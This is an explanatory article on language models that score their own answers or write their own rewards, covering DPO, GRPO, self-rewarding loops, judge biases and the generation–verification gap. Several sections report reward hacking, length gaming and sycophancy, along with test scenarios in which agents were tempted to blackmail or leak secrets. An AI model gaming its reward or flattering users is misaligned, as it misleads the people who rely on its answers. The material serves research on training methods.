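# Language models that write their own reward functions and judge their own outputs

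## Rewards, judges and who writes them

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase called post-training, much of which uses rewards. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. At first, the scores came from people, either directly or through a second model that imitated their choices. Language models now supply many of the scores. A model can score its own answers, judge its own scores, write a list of criteria for a grader to use, or write the reward as a computer program.

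Cost is one reason for the shift. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human preference label at about a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a model such as GPT-4o. Another reason is the hope of exceeding human performance. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that rewards learned from human preferences may limit a model to human-level performance. The worry is that a score produced by the system being trained can stop measuring what its designers wanted it to measure, in ways that depend on the training procedure.

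### The objective

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, and a *reward* is the number an action receives. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat, the situation is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$, the action is a whole answer $y$, and the policy $\pi$ is the model itself. The answer usually receives a single reward, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

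Post-training rarely maximises reward alone. The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point, subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

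The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $D$ and answers from the policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it becomes very large when the policy gives high probability to answers that are nearly impossible under the reference model. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalises this divergence more heavily.

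The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, while A earns 0 and B earns 1. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives B a 23% chance. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B more than 99.9%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever it would have earned.

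Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate and preserves variety. It does not improve the reward itself. It measures distance from the starting point, and a good answer can be as far away as a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the frozen reference model as a guard against exploitation of the reward, but also includes recent recipes that drop the penalty, such as those for the reasoning models OLMo 3 and Magistral.

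### From preferences and scores to updates

For most chat answers, nobody can write down a formula for $r$. The classic solution is a *learned reward model*, a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the gap between the two answers' scores into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$, $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. Developers then usually freeze the reward model and optimise the policy against it.

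Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form solution above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

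$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy's implied reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss does not depend on who picked the winner, so the judge can be a person, another model or the policy itself.

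*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains a model using scores for groups of its answers. It sampled 64 answers to each question and replaced each answer's score $r_i$ with $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, computed within the group. If one answer in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the normalised scores are about +1.73 and −0.58. Every token receives its answer's normalised score. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores, with a cap on the size of each step and a separate KL penalty. The group average replaces the value model, a second trained network that older methods need to estimate the policy's expected score. If all the answers in a group score the same, every normalised score is zero and the scores provide no training signal for that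 question.

Both methods use only comparisons among answers to the same prompt, so the updates would stay the same if the judge raised all its scores by the same amount, until scores reached the top of the scale and began to tie. If the judge raised its scores more for one style of answer, the updates would shift toward that style.

### Language models as judges

A *language-model judge* needs no training on preference pairs. Someone prompts an existing model with instructions, a question and one or more answers, and reads the verdict from its output. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a function with four inputs (the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference answer) and up to three outputs (a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement). The evaluation can be pointwise (scoring one answer), pairwise (choosing between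 two) or listwise (ranking many). Results of one type can't be reliably converted into another. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the second when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4's verdicts as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites this figure but cautions that it comes from chat assistants and does not establish reliability for every domain or set of criteria.

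The 2023 study also described three biases. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, one with verbosity bias favours longer answers, and one with self-enhancement bias favours its own answers. To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of similar answers, and most judges still favoured whichever came first. The researchers had too little data to decide whether judges showed self-enhancement bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found all three biases, and length swayed the judges more than order did.

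Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is arguably worse for training, because noise tends to average out over many examples while a consistent error pushes every update the same way.

### From human labels to written principles

Lambert traces how training on human preferences developed. In 2017, agents learned Atari games from human choices between clips of play. Language models later learned summarisation and instruction-following in the same way, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. Each step needed new human labels, typically tens of thousands.

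*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of that labour with about ten written principles. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer several times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In a second stage, a model was given a harmful prompt, two answers and a principle, and picked the better answer in a multiple-choice format. The researchers trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these choices and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmlessness.

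The term *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* comes from this method, but people kept a good deal of control over it. They wrote the principles, in what Bai and colleagues call a fairly ad hoc way, and still supplied the labels that determined what counted as helpful. The models wrote the critiques and rewrites in the first stage, but they contributed to the reward only by judging harmlessness.

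### What the model supplies, and whether it changes

Later systems hand over more to the language model, and they differ in two important respects. One is the part of the reward that the model supplies. It may supply only the *verdict*, under a standard that people wrote. It may supply the *criteria*, such as a rubric, which is a list of usually weighted points for a grader to check. Or it may supply the *reward program*, the code that computes the number, as in Eureka, a 2023 system for simulated robots. A person can read a rubric or program before training starts and object to specific lines, but can only check a sample of the verdicts because there are thousands of them.

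The other is whether the supplier changes while the policy trains. A *frozen* supplier applies the same function throughout training. A supplier *updated with the policy* shares its weights, so every change to the answers also changes the scoring. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues works this way, under a scoring prompt that people wrote. A *separate model* can also learn on its own schedule. One variant of the method in *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy. It also resets the reference model to the current policy, so the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves over many rounds. The reward model's labels are still derived from a fixed rule that checks whether an answer is correct.

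A *meta-judge* is a language model prompted to choose the better of two judgments of the same answer. A *majority-vote reward* is 1 for answers that match the most common answer among the model's own samples, and 0 for the others.

| Arrangement | What the language model supplies | Does the supplier change during training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that checks answers against a known solution | Nothing | No |
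| Reward model trained on human preferences | Verdicts, in imitation of human ones | Usually frozen; some recipes retrain it |
| AI feedback under human-written principles | Verdicts | Separate model, frozen while the policy trains |
| Self-rewarding loop | Verdicts | Updated with the policy |
| Loop with a meta-judge | Verdicts on answers and on judgments | Updated with the policy |
| Majority-vote or confidence reward | Verdicts, implicit in its samples or probabilities | Usually updated with the policy |
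| Self-written rubrics or principles | Criteria, and often verdicts too | Varies by system |
| Reward code | The reward program | Program fixed within a run; the model may rewrite it between runs |

### Drift, collapse and gaming

The *proxy score* is the number that training raises, and *true quality* is what the designers want that number to measure. Criteria that a model writes for itself can fail in three ways, which people often confuse.

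*Drift* is a change in the standard a judge applies while the task and the stated criteria stay the same. Researchers can detect it by having the early and late versions of a judge score the same answers and checking whether the scores differ systematically rather than randomly. Freezing the judge prevents drift but does not correct errors the judge already makes.

*Collapse* is a loss of both variety and accuracy as a model's outputs converge on a few high-scoring forms. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most common answer among several samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. The model had concentrated on answers it could already produce, but this was not collapse because its accuracy improved.

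*Gaming*, or reward hacking, raises the proxy score without raising true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. A model that games its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong target. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The second reward model is also a proxy and probably shares some of the first one's errors, so the test may well detect gaming late.

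A student who marks their own essays can fail in each of these ways. The teacher's marking sheet asks for a clear argument, evidence and good prose. If the student gives an essay a B in September and gives the same essay an A in March, using the same sheet, the marking has drifted. Gaming can happen even if the marking stays constant. The student notices that any quotation earns the marks for evidence and starts to open every essay with one, relevant or not, so the marks rise but the essays are no better. If by spring the student hands in nearly the same essay whatever the question, and most of these essays no longer answer it, the writing has collapsed, which a reader could see without looking at the marks.

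One failure can lead to another. A student who always writes the same kind of essay may start to judge other essays by how closely they match it, and a marker who has grown lenient towards quotations gives the student even more reason to use them. Gaming is the hardest failure to notice from inside the training, because the marks rise just as they would if the essays were improving. To tell gaming from real progress, someone needs an *anchor*, a signal about quality that the training cannot change, such as the teacher's own mark.

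## A model that scores its own answers

In a self-rewarding loop, one model both writes answers and scores them, and every round of training changes how it does both. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the best-known version in January 2024. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta had released the year before.

### One round of the loop

Before a model can train on its own scores, it has to be able to answer requests and to score answers in a fixed format. The researchers used human data to teach it both skills. For answering, they took 3,200 top-ranked examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. For judging, they used other prompts from the same collection, where people had ranked several answers but had not scored them or given reasons. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 examples wrote a short justification and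 a score out of five for each answer, and the researchers kept only the judgments where the order of the scores matched the human ranking. They also removed some of the judgments with the most common score, 4, which left 1,630 for training and 541 for testing. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 3,200 examples and the 1,630 training judgments to produce the first model in the series, $M_1$.

The scoring prompt tells the model to give each answer up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the basics usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from the perspective of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert, with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

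From there, each round has five steps:

1. A fixed model outside the loop, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the winner and loser of a preference pair. If all four tie, the prompt yields no pair.
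5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?" and the scores, which are invented here, come out as follows.

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: two correct sentences | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| B: correct advice on light, water and pruning | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| C: a long essay on herbs in general | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
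| D: advice to keep the soil soaked | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

B and D form the pair, and A and C drop out. DPO makes B more likely and D less likely. It does not use the size of the gap between their scores, so a win by 1.67 points counts the same as a win by a third of a point. Suppose the judge had overrated C for its length and scored it 5, 4 and 5. C would have been the preferred answer, the update would have favoured long general essays, and nothing in the round would have revealed the error.

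The losing answer matters in training. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5, without pairing them with losing answers, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### The argument for a judge that keeps learning

The case for the loop starts from the premise that agents better than people will need feedback better than people can give. A reward model learned from human choices may not provide that, and once frozen, it can't improve as the policy learns. Yuan and colleagues proposed to remove both limits by having the model judge its own answers. They reasoned that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at judging, and should then produce better preference pairs for the next round. They expected the effect to level off in practice, but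 thought it might do so above the level that the original human data could support.

This rests on the empirical assumption that one skill will transfer to another, which no theorem yet supports. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but it defines the reward as the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer rather than a verdict the model is prompted to give.

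### Results

The main results are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% for $M_1$, 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$, which put $M_3$ ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%) at the time. In direct comparisons, $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%, with the rest tied. The model trained on its own scores only twice, because the first of the paper's three iterations is ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data.

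In a small human check, three of the researchers compared each model's answers with the baseline's on 50 prompts, without knowing which was which, and decided each comparison by majority vote. The later models had larger leads, in line with GPT-4's judgments.

The judge also improved, but by less. On held-out pairs, $M_1$ agreed with the human ranking 78.7% of the time, $M_2$ 80.4% and $M_3$ 81.7%. Training used no new judging data after the seed set, so the gain is modest support for transfer. But a model fine-tuned without the seed judgments scored 65.1%, so the human-filtered data added 13.6 points and the two rounds of self-training added 3. Agreement with human rankings also can't show whether a judge has become better than people, because its score would fall whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

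### Length, mathematics and the wording of the prompt

Average answer length went from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. GPT-4, the outside evaluator, is known to score longer answers higher, so some of the rise in win rate may be due to length alone, a possibility Yuan and colleagues raised themselves.

The most direct evidence on this point comes from *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which reran the plain loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. It reported both the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts statistically for longer answers. Over three rounds, the raw rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after the first round but was back down to 24.0% after the third, when the answers were almost twice as long. So the first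 round improved the answers, and the other two mostly made them longer. This doesn't prove that the same happened with the 70B model, but I would be surprised if length had played no part there. Answers also kept getting longer in *SCOPE* (2026), a newer self-play system with a rubric judge, until the researchers penalised length.

Mathematics and reasoning barely benefited. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose by 0.34 points between $M_1$ and $M_3$, compared with 0.55 for the other categories. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak gains to how few of their seed prompts called for reasoning.

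The wording of the scoring prompt also affected the judge's accuracy. An earlier version described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. The model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 examples agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with that prompt and 65.1% with the additive prompt. People chose the prompt by checking candidates against human rankings, and their choice changed the judge's accuracy more than ten times as much as two rounds of self-training did.

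Later work has run the loop for longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took the plain method through four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the winners and losers. The gap between them shrank to a ninth of its original size. That starves DPO, as its gradient for a single pair makes clear:

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

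Here $\hat r$ is the policy's implied reward for the winner minus its implied reward for the loser. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ lies between 0 and 1. The last factor is the direction that makes the winner more likely minus the direction that makes the loser more likely, and these directions nearly cancel when the two answers are nearly the same. The worst answers had improved, which is good, but such similar pairs leave the model little to learn from. To fix this, the researchers took losers from the initial model whenever those scored lower, and looked for better winners from a temporary model trained one step ahead. This gave a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.69% for the plain loop with a similar amount of computation.

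### How much of the "self" is human

The model's own scores determined the preference pairs, but other parts of the training depended on people and other models. People wrote the 3,200 example answers and produced the rankings used to filter the 1,630 judgments. The researchers wrote the scoring criteria. Llama 2-Chat, which generated the new prompts, had been trained on more than a million human annotations. The researchers used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each round of DPO and which checkpoint to keep. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the newest answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint.

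An experiment in the paper's appendix left out the seed judgments. The model often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Since tied answers can't form a pair, the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The models still improved on the baseline but performed well below those in the main experiment, and the gap grew with each round.

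### Judging one step at a time

The weakness in mathematics plausibly comes from giving each solution a single score, which does little to locate an error in, say, the fourth of ten steps. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o judged mathematics in two formats. Its agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

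They rebuilt the loop around the second format. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the other five. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step. It also forms a preference pair with the candidate that won least often, so one solution yields a pair for every step. If all six candidates win equally often, the procedure discards the previous step and tries again from there. DPO then trains on pairs of steps instead of pairs of whole answers.

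On Qwen2.5-Math models, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks changed as follows between the seeded model and the third round of self-training:

| Model and method | Seeded model | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, whole-answer scores | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole-answer scores | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9% | 60.6% |

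The averages somewhat overstate the method's gains because they give two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), the same weight as larger ones. The 72B model solved eight more problems on those two, and those eight account for about four-fifths of the rise in its average. On MATH, a much larger set, the 72B model gained one point. The 7B model gained 3.8 points there, which is better evidence for the method.

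The judge didn't improve along with the actor. The seeded 72B model's accuracy on step comparisons was 95.6%, and it was still 95.6% three rounds later. The 7B model's accuracy stayed at around 92%. This is still a good way to train a model, but it isn't the mutual improvement that Yuan and colleagues were hoping for.

The model's skill at judging came from human labels and other models. The seed comparisons began with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual steps. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, then wrote verdicts with explanations, and the researchers kept those that matched the reward model's and stayed the same when the two steps were swapped. For the other half of the seed data, o1 divided 28,889 worked solutions into steps. By comparison, the three rounds of self-training used 2,400 questions in total.

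### Making the model's two rewards agree

A model trained with DPO has two internal rewards, the verdict it gives when prompted to judge and the reward implied by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's. Zhou and colleagues found that during the plain loop the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly as often as they would by chance. The prompted judge was the weaker of the two. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, it was right about 50% of the time for the base Mistral 7B and about 60% for the instruction-tuned version. Given that accuracy, the loop's small gains on these models are unsurprising.

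Their repair trains the two rewards to agree. For a pair of answers, let $P$ be the implied reward's probability distribution over which answer is better, and $Q$ the prompted judge's. When either is confident, meaning that it gives one answer a probability above $\tau = 0.7$, the loss pulls the other towards it:

$$\mathbb{I}(P>\tau)\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)\big] + \mathbb{I}(Q>\tau)\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+H(P)\big]$$

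The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the distribution's larger probability passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The entropy $H$ is largest at an even split, so including it stops the two rewards from agreeing by both settling at 50–50. Suppose the implied reward gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better and the prompted judge gives it 40%. Only the implied reward passes the threshold, so training moves the prompted judge's probability towards 90% and leaves the implied reward's unchanged. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both rewards score the same answer higher.

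With the repair, the length-controlled win rate of the basic Mistral 7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. The plain loop ended at 10.7%, and a version that took its labels from a strong external reward model reached 15.9%. The instruction-tuned model rose from 22.1% to 35.0% with the repair. Accuracy on GSM8K did not change.

Besides adding the agreement loss, the repaired method averaged its verdicts over four judging prompts and penalised longer answers. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the last round, the final score fell by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, with the largest drops coming from removing the agreement loss or the filter on pairs. That round had gained 6.4 points, so no single component explains most of the gain.

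If two judges make partly independent errors, the verdicts they agree on will be more reliable than those of either judge alone, and tests on RewardBench confirmed this. But both judges here share the same weights, and training them to agree reduces the independence that made their agreement informative. Over three rounds this did no visible harm, and on the instruction-tuned model the accuracy of agreed verdicts kept rising. Nobody has shown whether that would last for ten rounds.

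### What became of the loop by 2026

Most of the 2026 systems that still use a prompted self-judge no longer update it, and instead use a frozen copy of the model from before training. The practice is common enough that *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen Qwen3.5-9B as the judge in its baseline implementation of Yuan and colleagues' method.

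A model trained with a frozen copy of itself as judge can do nearly as well as one trained with a much larger judge. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. It scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 45.9 when a 30-billion-parameter model did the judging, and the gaps on three other benchmarks were smaller. The judging was easier than in the 2024 loop, because each question came with a rubric from an existing dataset and the judge only had to decide whether an answer met each criterion. I suspect the rubrics explain much of the result. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), which revises the reward as well as the policy, a frozen 9B model did all the judging. Revising the reward added 10.3 points over training the policy alone, within a point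 of the gain with a GPT model as grader.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety, which Yuan and colleagues had not tested. Qwen 3.6-27B received a Model Spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and a short list of domains and threats. It then wrote its own ethical dilemmas and grading criteria, and judged the answers. The reward was the share of criteria met multiplied by the share of the spec's sections satisfied, so an answer that scored zero on either earned no reward. The training data was all single-turn chat, but the improvement carried over to tests in which the model acted as an agent. In scenarios that tempt an email agent to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die, the average rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% after the model learned to imitate its best-scoring answers, and to 9.0% after reinforcement learning.

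Imitating high-scoring answers had not improved Llama 2 in 2024. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2026 model wrote its candidate answers with the spec in view and then learned to produce them without it, so the answers contained guidance that was missing from its training prompts. The spec, adapted largely from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, is a substantial human contribution. The researchers ran only one round, so we can't tell from the results whether a model can keep improving by training on its own judgments.

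In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model on its own outputs without labels, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One method was a simplified form of self-rewarding that put the score before a single answer and used no preference pairs. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, but all seven increased sycophancy (here, the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer) more often than they reduced it.

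*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) found that using a frozen judge's raw score as the reward made the model settle too early on whatever the judge scored highly, so it used the score only to adjust another signal. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), training a model against its own verdicts raised the pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. *S3Gym* (2026) had agents score their own moves in environments that also returned a true reward. The scores were only partly reliable, especially when the reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy, and even agents that judged their moves accurately did not necessarily improve.

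*J-Zero* (2026) still offers some support for the original argument against frozen judges. The policy kept improving for longer with a judge that trained alongside it than with a frozen one, because the trained judge could still tell answers apart as they got better. But that judge is a separate classifier with its own starting weights and training signal. *J-Zero* leaves for future work a prompted judge that adapts inside the loop, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues had in mind.

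## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

A model that trains on its own verdicts gets no information from outside, so its answers can improve only if the verdicts contain information that the model did not use when writing the answers. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, confirming that 97 × 89 is 8,633 is faster than finding those two factors. Whether a model can exploit this difference depends on the model and the task, and has to be tested.

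### Choosing between two samples

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. It writes two answers independently, then acts as judge and picks one. Both answers are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and then any choice will do. Both are wrong with probability 0.36, and then no choice helps. In the remaining 0.48 of cases exactly one is right, and the judge picks it with probability $a$. The accuracy of the chosen answer is

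$$0.16 + 0.48a$$

| Judge's accuracy when exactly one answer is right ($a$) | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 35.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 52% |
| 1 | 64% |

When a judge chooses between two sampled answers, accuracy rises by $p(1-p)(2a-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly and $a$ is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when only one is right. A judge that picks at random therefore adds nothing, and one that does worse than chance lowers accuracy. The gain also shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so it depends on the model's chance of solving each question, not just its average accuracy. Even a perfect judge can't help a model that always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the others, because its two samples are always both right or both wrong.

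Only the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs, with one right answer and one wrong, matters here, and its overall accuracy can be much higher. For example, a judge that can only tell easy questions from hard ones might mark every answer to an easy question right and every answer to a hard question wrong. If the model solves 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, the judge is correct 90% of the time. But it gives any two answers to the same question the same mark, so $a$ is 0.5 and the model learns nothing.

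Errors that the actor and the judge share are worse. A model that wrongly treats two events as independent will make that mistake in most of its samples and then approve it when judging. If every sample contains the mistake, the judge has no better answer to choose. If one sample avoids it, the judge may well mark that sample down, which puts $a$ below 0.5 and makes the mistake more common after training. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

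Developers can train a model to judge better, but the successful methods tend to use outside labels. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on judgments they had checked against known answers and preferences. The trained model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

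### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement that works for any number of samples. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's answers, such as the share that are correct. Let $s_g(x,y)$ be the score that judge $g$ gives answer $y$, and let $w$ convert scores into weights, for instance 1 for a score of at least 8 and 0 for anything lower. Reweighting the policy's answers produces a new distribution $\pi_g$, and the *generation–verification gap* is the improvement in quality:

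$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g) = J(\pi_g) - J(\pi), \qquad \pi_g(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\, w\big(s_g(x,y)\big)$$

In self-training, the policy and the judge are the same model. If $w(s)=\exp(s/\beta)$, then $\pi_g$ is the closed-form solution of the standard post-training objective with the judge's score as the reward. The gap is then the gain that one round of training would produce if it reproduced $\pi_g$ perfectly.

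Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which is the gain on each question divided by the room left for improvement, averaged over all questions. In the two-sample example with $a=0.75$, the gap is 12 points and the relative gap is 12/60, or 20%. The distinction matters for strong models, because one that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its judge.

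This measure needs no training run, which is an advantage because training can raise a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to judgment. When the researchers did train on self-filtered answers, their 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for, because they had also learned to put answers in the required format.

The main experiments used base models (models before post-training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On the GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap under nearly all the judging methods, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models had a positive gap, and when the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of pre-training computation.

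The absolute gap showed no such trend. A stronger judge widened the gap for a fixed policy, but a stronger policy narrowed it for a fixed judge, because its remaining errors were harder to spot. In self-training, the policy and the judge change at once. The absolute gains were also modest. The 72B Qwen-2 model's gap was between 2.1 and 2.5 points with each of three judging methods, and 3.7 when the researchers kept only answers that passed all three. Combining the methods helped because different ways of prompting the same model produce partly different errors.

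When the process was repeated on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7B to 72B. The chance that at least one of many samples was right also fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise correct answers that were rare among their samples, so training made them rarer. These models date from 2023 and 2024. If the relative gap has continued to grow with computation, it should be larger in current models, but a larger initial gap would not by itself prevent the gains from running out.

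### Puzzles and proofs

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between writing an answer and judging it. The intuition that checking is easier is strongest for computational gaps. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, while solving one is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently.

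Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The 72B Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its answers with its own verdicts added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. The 7B model solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Only the largest models tested, at 70B and 72B, benefited noticeably. Many of the others had improved their scores on school mathematics, where checking seems to have less of an advantage over solving. The researchers guess that pre-training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but very few of people checking Sudoku.

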